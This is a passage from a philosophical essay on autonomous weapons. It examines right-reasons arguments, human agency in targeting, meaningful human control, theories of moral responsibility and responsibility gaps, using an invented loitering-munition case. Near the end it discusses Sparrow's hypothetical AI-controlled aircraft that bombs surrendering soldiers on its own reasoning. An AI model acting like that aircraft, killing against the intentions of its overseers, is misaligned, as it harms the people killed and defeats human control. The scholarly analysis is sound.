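The argument starts from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is justified and how to fight it. That tradition demands a right intention from those who go to war, and Purves and colleagues extend the demand to the people who do the killing. They use the example of a soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but does it out of racism, and that of a sociopath whom moral considerations do not move. Most people would be uneasy about an army that sent out such soldiers as a matter of policy, even if the soldiers never broke a rule.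 (One need not accept just war theory to feel the force of this. A judge who reaches the correct verdict because of a bribe has also done something wrong.)

The second step is that a machine cannot have reasons. On the philosophical accounts that the paper draws on, someone acts for a reason only if they have a belief-like attitude about what counts in favour of the act, or hold that consideration in mind while acting. A machine does neither, so it is better compared to the sociopath.

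Purves and colleagues claim that there is always a strong moral reason against letting such weapons decide who dies, but that other reasons could outweigh it, for instance if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Their argument therefore doesn't support an absolute ban.

Other philosophers have disputed the argument. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares the weapons with real soldiers, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. A weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason would then be morally preferable to them. Only ideal troops would have an advantage over it, and even that might not be decisive if deploying the weapons saved lives.

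This reply is strong if the aim is to compare motives, but it is weaker against the requirement of agency. A soldier who kills out of hatred has still decided to kill, and other people can condemn him for it. If the concern is that somebody should decide, even a bad decision meets it, unlike a sensor match.

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, thinks the 2015 argument is unsound. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both that argument and the argument from responsibility gaps, and concludes that these weapons are not wrong in principle. One serious weakness of the 2015 argument is that it depends on the weapon's reasons. If the weapon is a tool, as the ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues hold, asking for its reasons makes no more sense than asking for a rifle's. The people who used the weapon are the ones who need the right reasons.

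The question then is whether a commander's reasons can apply to a strike that the commander did not choose. The 2022 paper considers the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it, but does not treat this as grounds for preferring human troops. If reasons can carry over in this way, the commander's reason applies to a strike only if it fits the vehicle that the munition hit. On this version, the right-reasons argument is nearly the same as the test of agency, and the answer depends on how specific the commander's intention has to be.

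### Four hard cases

Armies have long used force without deciding which individuals would be killed, so a standard that required a specific intention for every death would condemn much more than autonomous weapons. Jenkins and Purves (2016) made a similar point in *Robots and Respect*, a response to Sparrow on respect for enemy combatants, where they called the supposed distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones illusory. The concept of agency allows finer distinctions, though, which are easier to see by looking at particular weapons.

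**Artillery fired at an area.** A commander learns that an enemy company is in a wood and orders a barrage on the wood. Nobody chooses which soldiers the shells will kill, but few people would deny that the commander decided to attack that company. The ICRC's account of human targeting also allows for a person who chooses a specific "group of targets". A person can therefore intend to attack a specific group without singling out any of its members.

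The barrage on the wood is a decision about somebody because the commander has information that a particular company is there now. Shelling a crossroads all night in case someone uses it is different. The gunners know the place precisely, but they intend to hit whoever comes along.

One advantage of the munition over the shells is that it might not attack an ambulance that does not match the profile, whereas a shell destroys any ambulance it lands on. If the munition searched only that wood, for a few minutes, it would be hard to say why the commander had exercised less agency than with artillery. The agency objection applies more to large areas and long searches than to the use of a profile.

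The ICRC does not count a cruise missile as autonomous in the relevant sense, because its user intends it to hit a specific target at a specific time and may also be able to deactivate it on the way. Delay and distance alone do not break the connection between intention and result, since a target such as a headquarters building will still be the same building when the missile arrives.

The user intends to attack a specific building, but that intention covers the people in and around it only in general terms. Those people may also change before impact, leaving the intention out of date. Delay matters less when the reason for the attack concerns something that does not change, which is more often true of buildings than of vehicles.

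The US Defense Department's law of war manual describes landmines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". A soldier who lays one knows its position to the metre but not who will set it off or when, and knowing the place precisely does not make up for that ignorance.

A fence changes the case somewhat. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, gives the example of anti-personnel mines that defend a fixed installation, in marked ground fenced off from civilians. The soldier who lays those mines has a reason that applies to most people who would cross the fence, because they are probably attacking the installation. That reason does not apply to a lost child or a deserter, and nobody will be there to notice the exception. According to Boulanin and colleagues, warning signs and fences were in practice ineffective at reducing the risks to civilians.

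The right-reasons argument also has an odd consequence for mines. Purves and colleagues imagine a mine with sensors good enough to tell soldiers from civilians. They concede that their objection applies to this mine but not to a traditional one, because only this mine would choose whom to kill. They add that it might still be the better weapon overall, since it would spare civilians. But it is strange for the objection to apply to a mine that spares children and not to one that kills anyone who steps on it. In both cases the soldier who laid the mine made no decision about the victim. The ICRC avoids this result by looking at the user, and it sees no clear technical line between an "automated" mine and an "autonomous" one.

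Suppose a commander tells a soldier to hold a road overnight and fire on any enemy vehicle that approaches. The commander's intention is as general as it would be with the munition, but the soldier will see each vehicle and have to decide whether to shoot. A commander need not have a specific intention as long as somebody forms one before the weapon fires.

Defenders of autonomous weapons like this comparison best, because commanders delegate all the time. It works only if the munition can replace the soldier as a decision-maker as well as carry out the soldier's task, and a munition does not form intentions. The commander and the soldier on the road each decide something, but with an unsupervised munition only the commander does, so the commander's own intention has to be specific enough that the soldier's is not needed.

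### Must someone reason about every use of force?

Boulanin and colleagues consider a strict standard under which a human reasons affirmatively about every use of force. This standard would settle most of these cases quickly, and it is attractive because it draws a clear line. The ICRC reports that some people find it difficult to say when a decision has passed from a human to a machine. Under the strict standard, no one needs to find that point, because a person must reason afresh each time.

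It is hard to say what counts as one use of force. If each death is a separate use, the barrage on the wood fails the strict view's test, and so does almost every bomb. If the whole barrage is one use, the strict view accepts a single decision about a group, and someone will ask why a munition's 20-minute search against a known column is not also one use. States disagree in a similar way about what counts as an "attack" in law. A defender of the strict view could answer that the gunners direct every shell at a place they have chosen, while the munition's sensors determine where its warhead goes. That difference is real, but it concerns only the place. A person who picks a wood may not have reasoned about the people in it any more than a person who picks a column has.

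It is also unclear how much reasoning would be enough. Boulanin and colleagues leave open whether, and in which circumstances, approving a machine's proposal or merely not vetoing it would count as sufficient engagement.

The hard cases support a less strict requirement: somebody must have decided to attack this target, or a limited group that they had good grounds to believe was there, and their reason for attacking must still hold at the moment of the strike. Artillery fire against a known company and a cruise missile aimed at a headquarters meet this requirement, but a mine in open country does not. The requirement is vaguer than the strict view, because "limited" and "good grounds" are matters of degree, but it does not imply that nobody decided on most attacks in modern warfare.

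### The running case, and why the odds are not enough

The commander of the 20-minute munition might pass or fail this test with the same settings, depending on what the commander knows. If a reconnaissance aircraft has just seen a column enter the square, the release resembles the barrage on the wood. The commander does not know which vehicle the munition will hit, or on which road, but intends to attack that column. If the commander only knows that enemy armour often passes through, the release is closer to laying a mine that lasts for 20 minutes.

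The 48-hour variant cannot pass in the same way, because some of the vehicles it may strike on the second night are not in the square at release, and their crews may not yet have orders to go there. The commander has only a reason to destroy enemy armour in general.

Much of the debate about such weapons concerns the risk of hitting the wrong target. Suppose that vehicles which match the profile but are not lawful targets, such as armoured ambulances, enter the square at an invented average rate of 0.05 an hour, or one every 20 hours. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance that none arrives in t hours is e^(−0.05t), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05t). The last column gives the same chance for a rate ten times lower, which a narrower profile might achieve.

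| Length of search | Average number of wrong matches | Chance of at least one | Chance at a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.017 | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 2 hours | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 12 hours | 0.6 | 45% | 5.8% |
| 48 hours | 2.4 | 91% | 21% |

To bring the 48-hour search down to the 20-minute search's 1.7% risk, engineers would have to make wrong matches 144 times rarer, or about one every four months. The model is crude: it leaves out vehicles already in the square at release, counts a convoy of ambulances as several independent arrivals rather than one event, and ignores that a military vehicle can stop being a lawful target after it enters. But no plausible correction would make the two searches similar in risk.

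A low number in this table does not show that anyone decided on the attack. The commander who approved a release only because planning software listed it next could have had a figure as low as 1.7% and still had no reason to give for the crews' deaths.

Conversely, a gunner who fires at a shape in the smoke, knowing there is a one-in-three chance that it is an ambulance, has taken an appalling risk but has plainly decided to fire at that shape. Risk and agency therefore need separate assessments, and a test report on the munition's error rate is evidence only about the risk.

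### Which controls restore agency

Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need three kinds of control: control on the weapon, control on its surroundings, and human supervision. The mix depends on the circumstances, and the three kinds differ in how well they make a weapon's effects more certain and how well they keep human intent in the attack.

Most controls on the weapon only lower risk. A narrower target profile, a list of places the weapon must not strike, and a small warhead all reduce the harm it is likely to do to the wrong people, but they give the commander no information about the vehicle the munition will hit. A self-destruct mechanism also mainly reduces risk, although it does stop the weapon from outlasting the decision to use it.

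Limits on time and area are the exception because they can make the commander's intention specific, but only if they are tight enough and the commander knows enough about what is inside them. If the search covers one valley for the ten minutes in which a known column is passing through, the commander intends to attack that column rather than anything that matches the target profile. Cutting the time limit from 48 hours to six over the same 25 square kilometres makes accidents less likely but leaves the intention as general as before.

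Controls on the surroundings include exclusion zones, barriers and warnings, which armies and navies already use with air defences and sea mines. They keep the wrong people away, and can do so very well at sea or in the desert, but they give no reason to attack the vehicles that remain. If a commander has decided to attack a column and the area is otherwise empty, these controls help the munition carry out that decision, but they could not have produced it. An enemy can also interfere with such measures or ignore them.

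Human-machine interaction is the kind of control that can restore a specific intention after a weapon is released. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who selects the target and applies the force by remote control, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can override it or shut it down. With a human in the loop, the weapon is no longer autonomous, and the problem of agency disappears as long as the person actually deliberates. Armed sentry guns usually work this way now. The gun detects and tracks a target, then passes control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire.

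A human on the loop restores the power to hold fire, which was Leveringhaus's concern. Whether it restores a decision to attack is less certain, since the operator may do nothing at all and the munition will strike anyway. It is reasonable to treat silence as a decision if the operator saw this vehicle, had time to think about it and knew that silence meant an attack. Otherwise the operator is a safety device. (Whether people in this position really think for themselves, or simply go along with the machine, is a separate problem.)

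Whether a person decided on this attack depends a good deal on the equipment. An operator who watches the vehicle on video can notice its crew climbing out, while one who sees a symbol on a radar screen cannot. The delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response, called latency, ranges from milliseconds to minutes. A vehicle at 60 kilometres an hour travels a kilometre in one minute, so with a delay that long, a strike approved for an open road may take place in a village.

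If the enemy jams the link, whether a person is still deciding on the attacks depends on what the weapon is programmed to do when it loses contact. If it stops attacking, the decision stays with people. If it continues alone, its time limit and target profile may keep the risk low, but its later strikes reflect only the commander's general intention at release.

Supervision also helps the 48-hour variant, although needing a crew makes it a different weapon in practice. If operators work four-hour shifts, the search takes twelve of them, and the last starts 44 hours after the release. That operator can decide whether to attack the vehicle on the screen only if they know what the commander wanted the attack to achieve and whether the commander still wants it. If the shifts hand over only the controls, the twelfth operator can check that the vehicle is a tank but cannot say why it should be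 destroyed.

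## When a person is morally responsible for a killing

Deciding on an attack and being responsible for the deaths usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A gunner who decides to fire on a vehicle may not be responsible for the deaths if an officer lied to him about who was inside, while the careless commander of the 48-hour munition may be responsible for deaths that nobody decided on. Applying the ethical standard therefore requires some account of when a person is responsible for a killing.

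### Causing, answering, blame and repair

People use "responsible" for at least four relations between a person and a death, and arguments about a strike easily stall when the speakers mean different ones.

The simplest relation a person can have to a death is causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but their ignorance casts doubt on whether they are morally responsible for it, or at least on whether they are to blame. Young children can also cause deaths, and their moral responsibility is in doubt too.

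A person is answerable for a death when others can rightly ask them to justify their part in it. This does not imply that they did wrong. Some philosophers think a person can be morally responsible for an act that deserves neither praise nor blame. Killing an enemy tank crew in a lawful and necessary attack may be such an act, though the crew's families can still ask why it was necessary.

Blame requires more than answerability, because the person must have done something wrong and have no adequate excuse for it.

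The duty to put things right after a killing can arise without blame. Suppose a battery shells an enemy position after careful checks and kills civilians sheltering in a cellar that nobody could have detected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the army would commit a new wrong if it then hid what happened or left the survivors in the rubble. People who did not cause a death, such as members of a government that came to power after the war, can also have this duty.

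The four relations give different results for the commander who releases the invented munition:

| What the munition hits | Did the commander cause it? | Is the commander answerable? | To blame? | Duty to put things right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tank in the column that the commander meant to stop | Yes, with others | Yes | No, if the attack was justified | Care for any survivors |
| An ambulance that careful reconnaissance missed | Yes, with others | Yes, for the release and the checks | No | Yes |
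| An ambulance on the second night of an unsupervised 48-hour search | Yes, with others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An ambulance, because the supplier hid a fault | Yes, with others | Yes, for relying on the supplier | No, unless there were warning signs | Yes, though the supplier has a heavier one |

An army that pays the families of the ambulance crew has made some amends, but the families do not learn from the payment why the munition was searching that road or whether anyone was at fault. The ICRC's standard mainly concerns the demand for an explanation, and then blame if the explanation is bad.

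### What people react to

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson approached responsibility through people's feelings about how others treat them. Someone who treads on another person's hand by accident, while trying to help, may cause as much pain as someone who does it out of contempt, but the injured person will resent the contempt in a way they will not resent the accident. Strawson calls feelings such as resentment and gratitude "reactive attitudes". In his view, holding people responsible is largely a matter of responding to the goodwill, ill will or indifference they show.

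Strawson sorts the pleas that can soften resentment into two kinds. Pleas like "He didn't know" or "He had to do it" excuse the person for a particular injury, but others may still resent or thank him for other things. Pleas like "He's only a child" remove the person, at least partly, from the relations in which people resent and thank each other, and invite what he calls the objective attitude. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to a person may manage, treat or avoid them, but cannot reason with them.

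Only the objective attitude makes sense towards a munition. Engineers can test, repair or scrap it, but nobody can usefully demand that it show more regard for people. "The machine did it" is therefore a poor excuse in Strawson's terms. A bereaved family learns something about the speaker's attitude towards them from "I didn't know", but "the machine did it" leaves them wondering whose attitude, if anyone's, lay behind the attack.

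Starting from feelings is difficult partly because people in war often resent enemies who have done them no wrong. Strawson's account concerns which reactions are appropriate, so applying it to a strike still requires deciding what counts as a good excuse.

Later philosophers have disagreed about whether these reactions all respond to one kind of responsibility. David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes the three conceptions in its title. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Suppose the commander leaves the munition searching near a farm. The act may reveal a careless character, others can ask why 48 hours seemed reasonable, and the farmer's family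 can resent how little the commander valued their lives.

Shoemaker thinks an attitude can reflect on who a person is even when it is pointless to ask them for reasons. One of his examples is a mother who cannot stop caring about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless.

Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper with the same main title, denies that there are three kinds of responsibility. She argues that being morally responsible for something means being open, in principle, to demands to justify it. She thinks the mother does have reasons, such as the life she has shared with her son. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others.

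Smith's view is easier to apply to attacks because we need to ask only whether it makes sense to demand that each person involved justify the death. Shoemaker's distinction is still a useful warning, because a commander might have an excellent military reason for the release and never have thought about the farm. Smith's view can also account for this case. She holds people responsible for what they fail to notice, since what people notice generally reflects what they think matters.

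### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew well enough what they were doing.

On one familiar view, having control means being able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones shows any sign of refusing. Jones does it on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that Black needs some way to know what Jones will do. If earlier causes settle Jones's choice, some philosophers will deny that he is responsible, and if they do not, he may have had an alternative.

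In a military version of the case, an operator approves a strike after careful thought, unaware that a software fault would have launched the missile even if she had refused. The fault played no part in her decision, and it would be odd for her to cite it as an excuse. If she had known about the fault, though, she would have known that neither approving nor refusing could change the outcome. The power to hold fire may matter less in itself than as a sign that the person's own decision makes a difference.

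In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base moral responsibility on how a person comes to act, not on what else they could have done. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain this theory and adapt it to weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Fischer and Ravizza call the relevant kind of control "guidance control", and it has two conditions.

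A person is morally responsible for a killing only if the process that led to it was moderately responsive to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, that process must allow the person to recognise a strong reason for acting differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic person may agree that they ought to go out and help someone in the street, yet find it extremely difficult to leave the house. Unlike an ordinary decision, their phobia does not change in response to a reason they accept.

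The process must also be the person's own. They must believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result. A brainwashed person fails this condition because, even if they respond well to reasons, the reasons are someone else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the outcome. A commander who releases a munition knowing that it is unpredictable is in a similar position.

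Control can fail in war in several ways. A conscript may fire because an officer is pointing a pistol at him. A soldier on stimulants after three nights without sleep may no longer be able to stop when he sees a reason to. If an enemy hacks a munition and redirects it, the commander loses control of it, but would still bear some responsibility if he had ignored warnings about its security.

People probably lack the necessary knowledge more often. Informants lie, maps go out of date, and a building that was a barracks last month may now shelter refugees. Ignorance excuses a person only if they were not at fault for it, so a commander who never opened the test report is not excused by not knowing what was in it.

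A person can be morally responsible for a killing without knowing who the victim will be. Someone who leaves a bomb in a railway station has no idea who will die and is fully to blame for every death. Likewise, the commander of the 48-hour munition cannot escape blame by saying that he did not know which family would drive past. These cases cast doubt on the ICRC's suggestion that a general intention reduces a person's responsibility. A general intention more clearly reduces the person's ability to justify a particular death.

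### Why a cause is not enough

The ICRC wants a justification for a strike as well as its cause because these are different things, even when people ask for them in the same words. Smith points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, since nobody can sensibly ask a person to justify their height. "Why did the munition strike this carrier?" could be a request for either. A fuller sensor record might help a commander avoid the next mistake, but no amount of detail would make it a reason for killing the crew.

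On Smith's account, a commander who has no reasons to give for a killing is still responsible for it as long as it makes sense to ask him for reasons. It can make sense even if he never consciously considered his reasons or has forgotten them. The ICRC's view that people establish moral responsibility by giving reasons would, taken literally, excuse a commander who acted thoughtlessly. It is better to say that people meet their responsibility by giving reasons. On this view, the danger of autonomous weapons is that the user owes an answer about each death and has nothing specific to say.

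Smith adds the words "in principle" because there may be nobody able to demand an answer. The crew of the carrier are dead, and their government may never learn who launched the munition. The commander is still answerable to them, in Smith's sense, even if the operation is never made public.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from a single person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. They treat the weapon as part of the process through which people decide and act, so the questions of whether that process responds to reasons and who owns it apply to the operators, the screens and the munition together.

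They choose Fischer and Ravizza's theory partly because it does not base responsibility on a special human power to escape ordinary causes. If it did, handing any decision to a machine might automatically remove human responsibility. Under this theory, whether people remain responsible depends on how the system works and on what the people around it understand.

Their version of reason-responsiveness is called tracking, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer watches Federer serve for the match at Wimbledon, turns off the television and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer does win when play resumes, so the viewer is right, but only by luck, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Nozick says that a person knows something only if they would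 not believe it if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. The equivalent tests for the munition are:

- If this vehicle were not one that the relevant people had reason to destroy, the munition would not strike it.
- If it were such a vehicle, the munition would strike it.

A good test record does not establish either of these. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that was trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and made no mistakes on new ones. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, and would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A munition could likewise pass its tests by detecting convoys if all the enemy vehicles in its training images were travelling in one.

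Tracking has to cover people's reasons as well as facts about the world. If a change in the facts gives the people in charge a reason to call off the attack, the system has to change its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the system does not have to respond perfectly, and that someone must set a reasonable threshold for its reliability.

Their other condition, tracing, is about ownership. Responsibility can begin before the harmful act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged him, the responsibility would trace back to that person. To satisfy tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them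 to account for those effects.

Tracing therefore requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, not just someone to blame afterwards. Naming a responsible officer would not by itself meet this requirement. Some older theories would make naming one fairly easy, because they tie responsibility to whether blame or punishment would change behaviour. Critics object that these theories could sometimes justify treating a person as blameworthy when everyone knows he is innocent.

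### The munition and a remotely piloted strike

Suppose that halfway through the 20-minute search, the defenders blow up the bridge the column is heading for. If an operator hears the news and can abort, the system of people and munition responds to the change and so tracks the commander's reason. The system does not track that reason if there is no operator.

Meaningful control also depends on the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers can improve control by removing difficult situations, for example by building separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal with cyclists. By the same reasoning, a munition that cannot recognise an ambulance might be under meaningful control in an empty desert but not near a village. However, using it only in an empty desert would not protect a target's crew who wanted to surrender, because a munition without an operator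 would strike them anyway.

The 20-minute release would satisfy tracing if the commander has trained with the munition, knows that a tractor can match its profile and accepts that others will hold him to account for its strikes. These conditions are demanding. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, writes that before using such a weapon a general would have to consider, among other things, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could shut it down immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well the operators are trained. Official procedures may require all of this, but a tired commander may still be unable to do it.

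A drone pilot who watches a car for an hour and then fires a missile at it has clearly decided on that attack. The strike may still fail the tracking test. If the camera cannot distinguish a child from an adult, the pilot would see the same thing whether or not there were children in the car, so the system would not respond to the most important fact even with a human in the loop.

Tracing can fail here as well. Suppose the pilot fires because an analyst, relying on the location of a mobile phone, said the passengers were fighters. The pilot knows he will have to answer for the strike but does not know how weak the evidence is. The analyst knows the evidence is weak but regards it as a lead for others to check. With a remotely piloted aircraft, somebody always chooses the target, but there may be nobody in a position to answer properly for the choice.

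Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that meaningful control requires a human to make a decision close in time to each attack. Mark Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep enough control without anyone involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require a human to be close to the attack in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They think robots attacking without supervision in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful control.

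Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, have a more practical objection to control that ends at activation. They call this policy "boxed autonomy" because people set the target parameters, time limit and borders, then leave the weapon to work within them. They think it suits many planned attacks on known targets that people can locate, but not attacks on targets that turn up unexpectedly. Their example is the Harpy NG, a loitering munition that can patrol for several hours, during which civilians may enter the area or the enemy may deliberately do something surprising.

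### Whose reasons count

Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not settle whose reasons are relevant. The reasons could be those of the operator or commander, but also those of designers, legislators or policymakers. The two philosophers suggest that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules and perhaps ignore its driver's private interpretation of them.

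Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when it is used unlawfully. They consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack, to gain an advantage. The weapon does what the commander wants, though not what lawmakers want, and the commander is plainly culpable. They accept this result because they claim only that control is necessary for a morally acceptable system, not that it is sufficient.

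The conclusion is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition. If the system must respond to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, those surely include the reasons against killing civilians. "Relevant reasons" can mean the reasons a person acts on or the reasons they ought to act on. On the first meaning, the criminal's obedient weapon meets the definition. On the second, it is not under meaningful human control, which seems to excuse the person who least deserves it. The first meaning is better for determining who is responsible for a strike, but a government needs the second to decide which weapons to allow.

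Others also think the account needs repair before engineers can use it. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account to make it easier to put into practice. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn the tracking condition into design requirements for cars that can switch between a human driver and an autopilot. They compare it with a concept of control from engineering and traffic psychology.

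Cars are an easier case than weapons. Most road users want to avoid a collision, and traffic law settles many of the conflicts between them. But an enemy will study what a munition responds to and exploit it, for instance by disguising a troop carrier or moving alongside ambulances. The commander also has reasons at several levels, such as winning the campaign, stopping a particular column and sparing a crew that surrenders. A munition can serve the first two well but be unable to respond to the third.

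### Many hands

Responsibility is harder to trace when many people contribute to one result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airliner with a collision-avoidance system, which the pilot can override but normally defers to in a split-second emergency. Before flying, he should check that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have somebody else check. If he could have done so and did not, he may be responsible for a collision even if he could not prevent it once it was imminent. But he also has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was careless, the responsibility may trace back to that person. The designers have a duty not to make the pilot's checks unreasonably difficult.

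On this view, the user of a munition must find out whether it will allow him to act on his reasons, and its manufacturers must make that possible. A supplier who keeps the target profile secret from the commander takes on responsibility that would otherwise be the commander's.

Responsibility can also lie with whoever set up the choice. In a well-known case, a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner for execution and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces back to the captain. Something similar may be true when an operator gets three seconds to veto a strike. The people who set that limit left little time for a decision and have more to answer for than an operator who ran out of time.

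The words "at least one person" may make the tracing condition too easy to satisfy. A chief engineer who understands a munition thoroughly and accepts that people will hold her to account for what it does could satisfy the condition for every strike, including one by a commander who has no idea how the munition works. She can give reasons for building it, but not for releasing it over a particular road on a particular day. The condition would fit the ICRC's standard better if one of the people who understand the system had to be a user who chose the attack.

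A system fails the tracing requirement if no single person both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, the programmers know the machine's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take care of that. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine, because they have too little training or experience with it. If the machine then kills the wrong people, there is arguably a responsibility gap. Training could close this gap, although Sparrow has argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon can leave nobody fairly answerable, however careful its makers and users have been.

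## Whether autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible

Training cannot close the responsibility gap that Robert Sparrow described in 2007. If he is right, nobody can meet the ethical standard when using certain weapons.

### Machines that keep learning

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap*, an article about learning machines in general. It starts from the usual practice, in which the operator is responsible for a machine that works as the manual says, because the operator knew from the manual what to expect, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. Sometimes neither is at fault. If a vehicle on Mars falls into a hole while a NASA technician is steering it through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss.

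Machines that keep learning in use do not fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over what these machines do to take responsibility for it.

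He thinks modern societies cannot do without such machines, so morality and law will have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow reached a harsher conclusion about weapons, which states have sometimes agreed to give up.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, a paper unrelated to the Article 36 briefing of the same name, imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knows what it is doing and has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom to charge here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

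1. People fight a war justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible, fairly, for the deaths they cause.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its own targets. Its orders influence its choices but do not settle them.
3. It is unfair to hold the designers or programmers responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible, for the same reason.
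5. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. There is no other candidate.
7. So nobody is responsible for the deaths that such a weapon causes, and using it in war is wrong.

The sixth premise is implicit in the paper. Sparrow bases the first premise mainly on respect. He thinks that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and the reasons for the killing. He adds that nobody could prosecute war crimes if there were no one to charge, which would make wars worse. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find a responsible person, and he counts anti-personnel mines among them.

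Sparrow says that a manufacturer who warns buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets passes the risk to whoever deploys it. More importantly, he argues, a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers never built in, so holding the programmers responsible would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow finds the commander a more plausible candidate for responsibility. Armies already hold an officer responsible when shells land off target, because the officer accepted that risk by giving the order to fire. Sparrow agrees that the same applies to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon really chooses its targets, he thinks the officer would be punished for decisions the officer did not make.

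As for the machine, one could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in such a way that people would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. (The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up this premise, which it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.)

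Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own decisions that their officers do not fully control them, yet they do not understand enough to deserve full blame. He expects the weapons to come to occupy the same intermediate position and to remain there for the foreseeable future. An army could still punish the commander, but then it would treat its own officer unjustly to meet its obligation to the enemy.

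### How much autonomy the argument needs

The invented munition is far from that middle ground, since it has no goals of its own that could lead it to prefer dead enemies to prisoners. In 2007 Sparrow wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. By his account, the commander who releases the munition is responsible for what it hits, much as an artillery officer is. Anyone who claims that today's autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible needs a different argument, perhaps one like Matthias's about machines that learn.

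That claim better fits weapons that keep learning after activation. But the ICRC regards such weapons as likely to be indiscriminate by nature, so the responsibility gap may arise mostly with weapons that the law forbids on other grounds.

Some critics deny that machines can occupy the middle ground. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption. One way to make this objection is to ask how a weapon can decide enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not enough to bear any itself. If it only carries out what people built into it, the decision is theirs. This attacks the second premise, that the weapon makes its own choices. Sparrow can reply that something can fall between a tool and a responsible agent, as children do.

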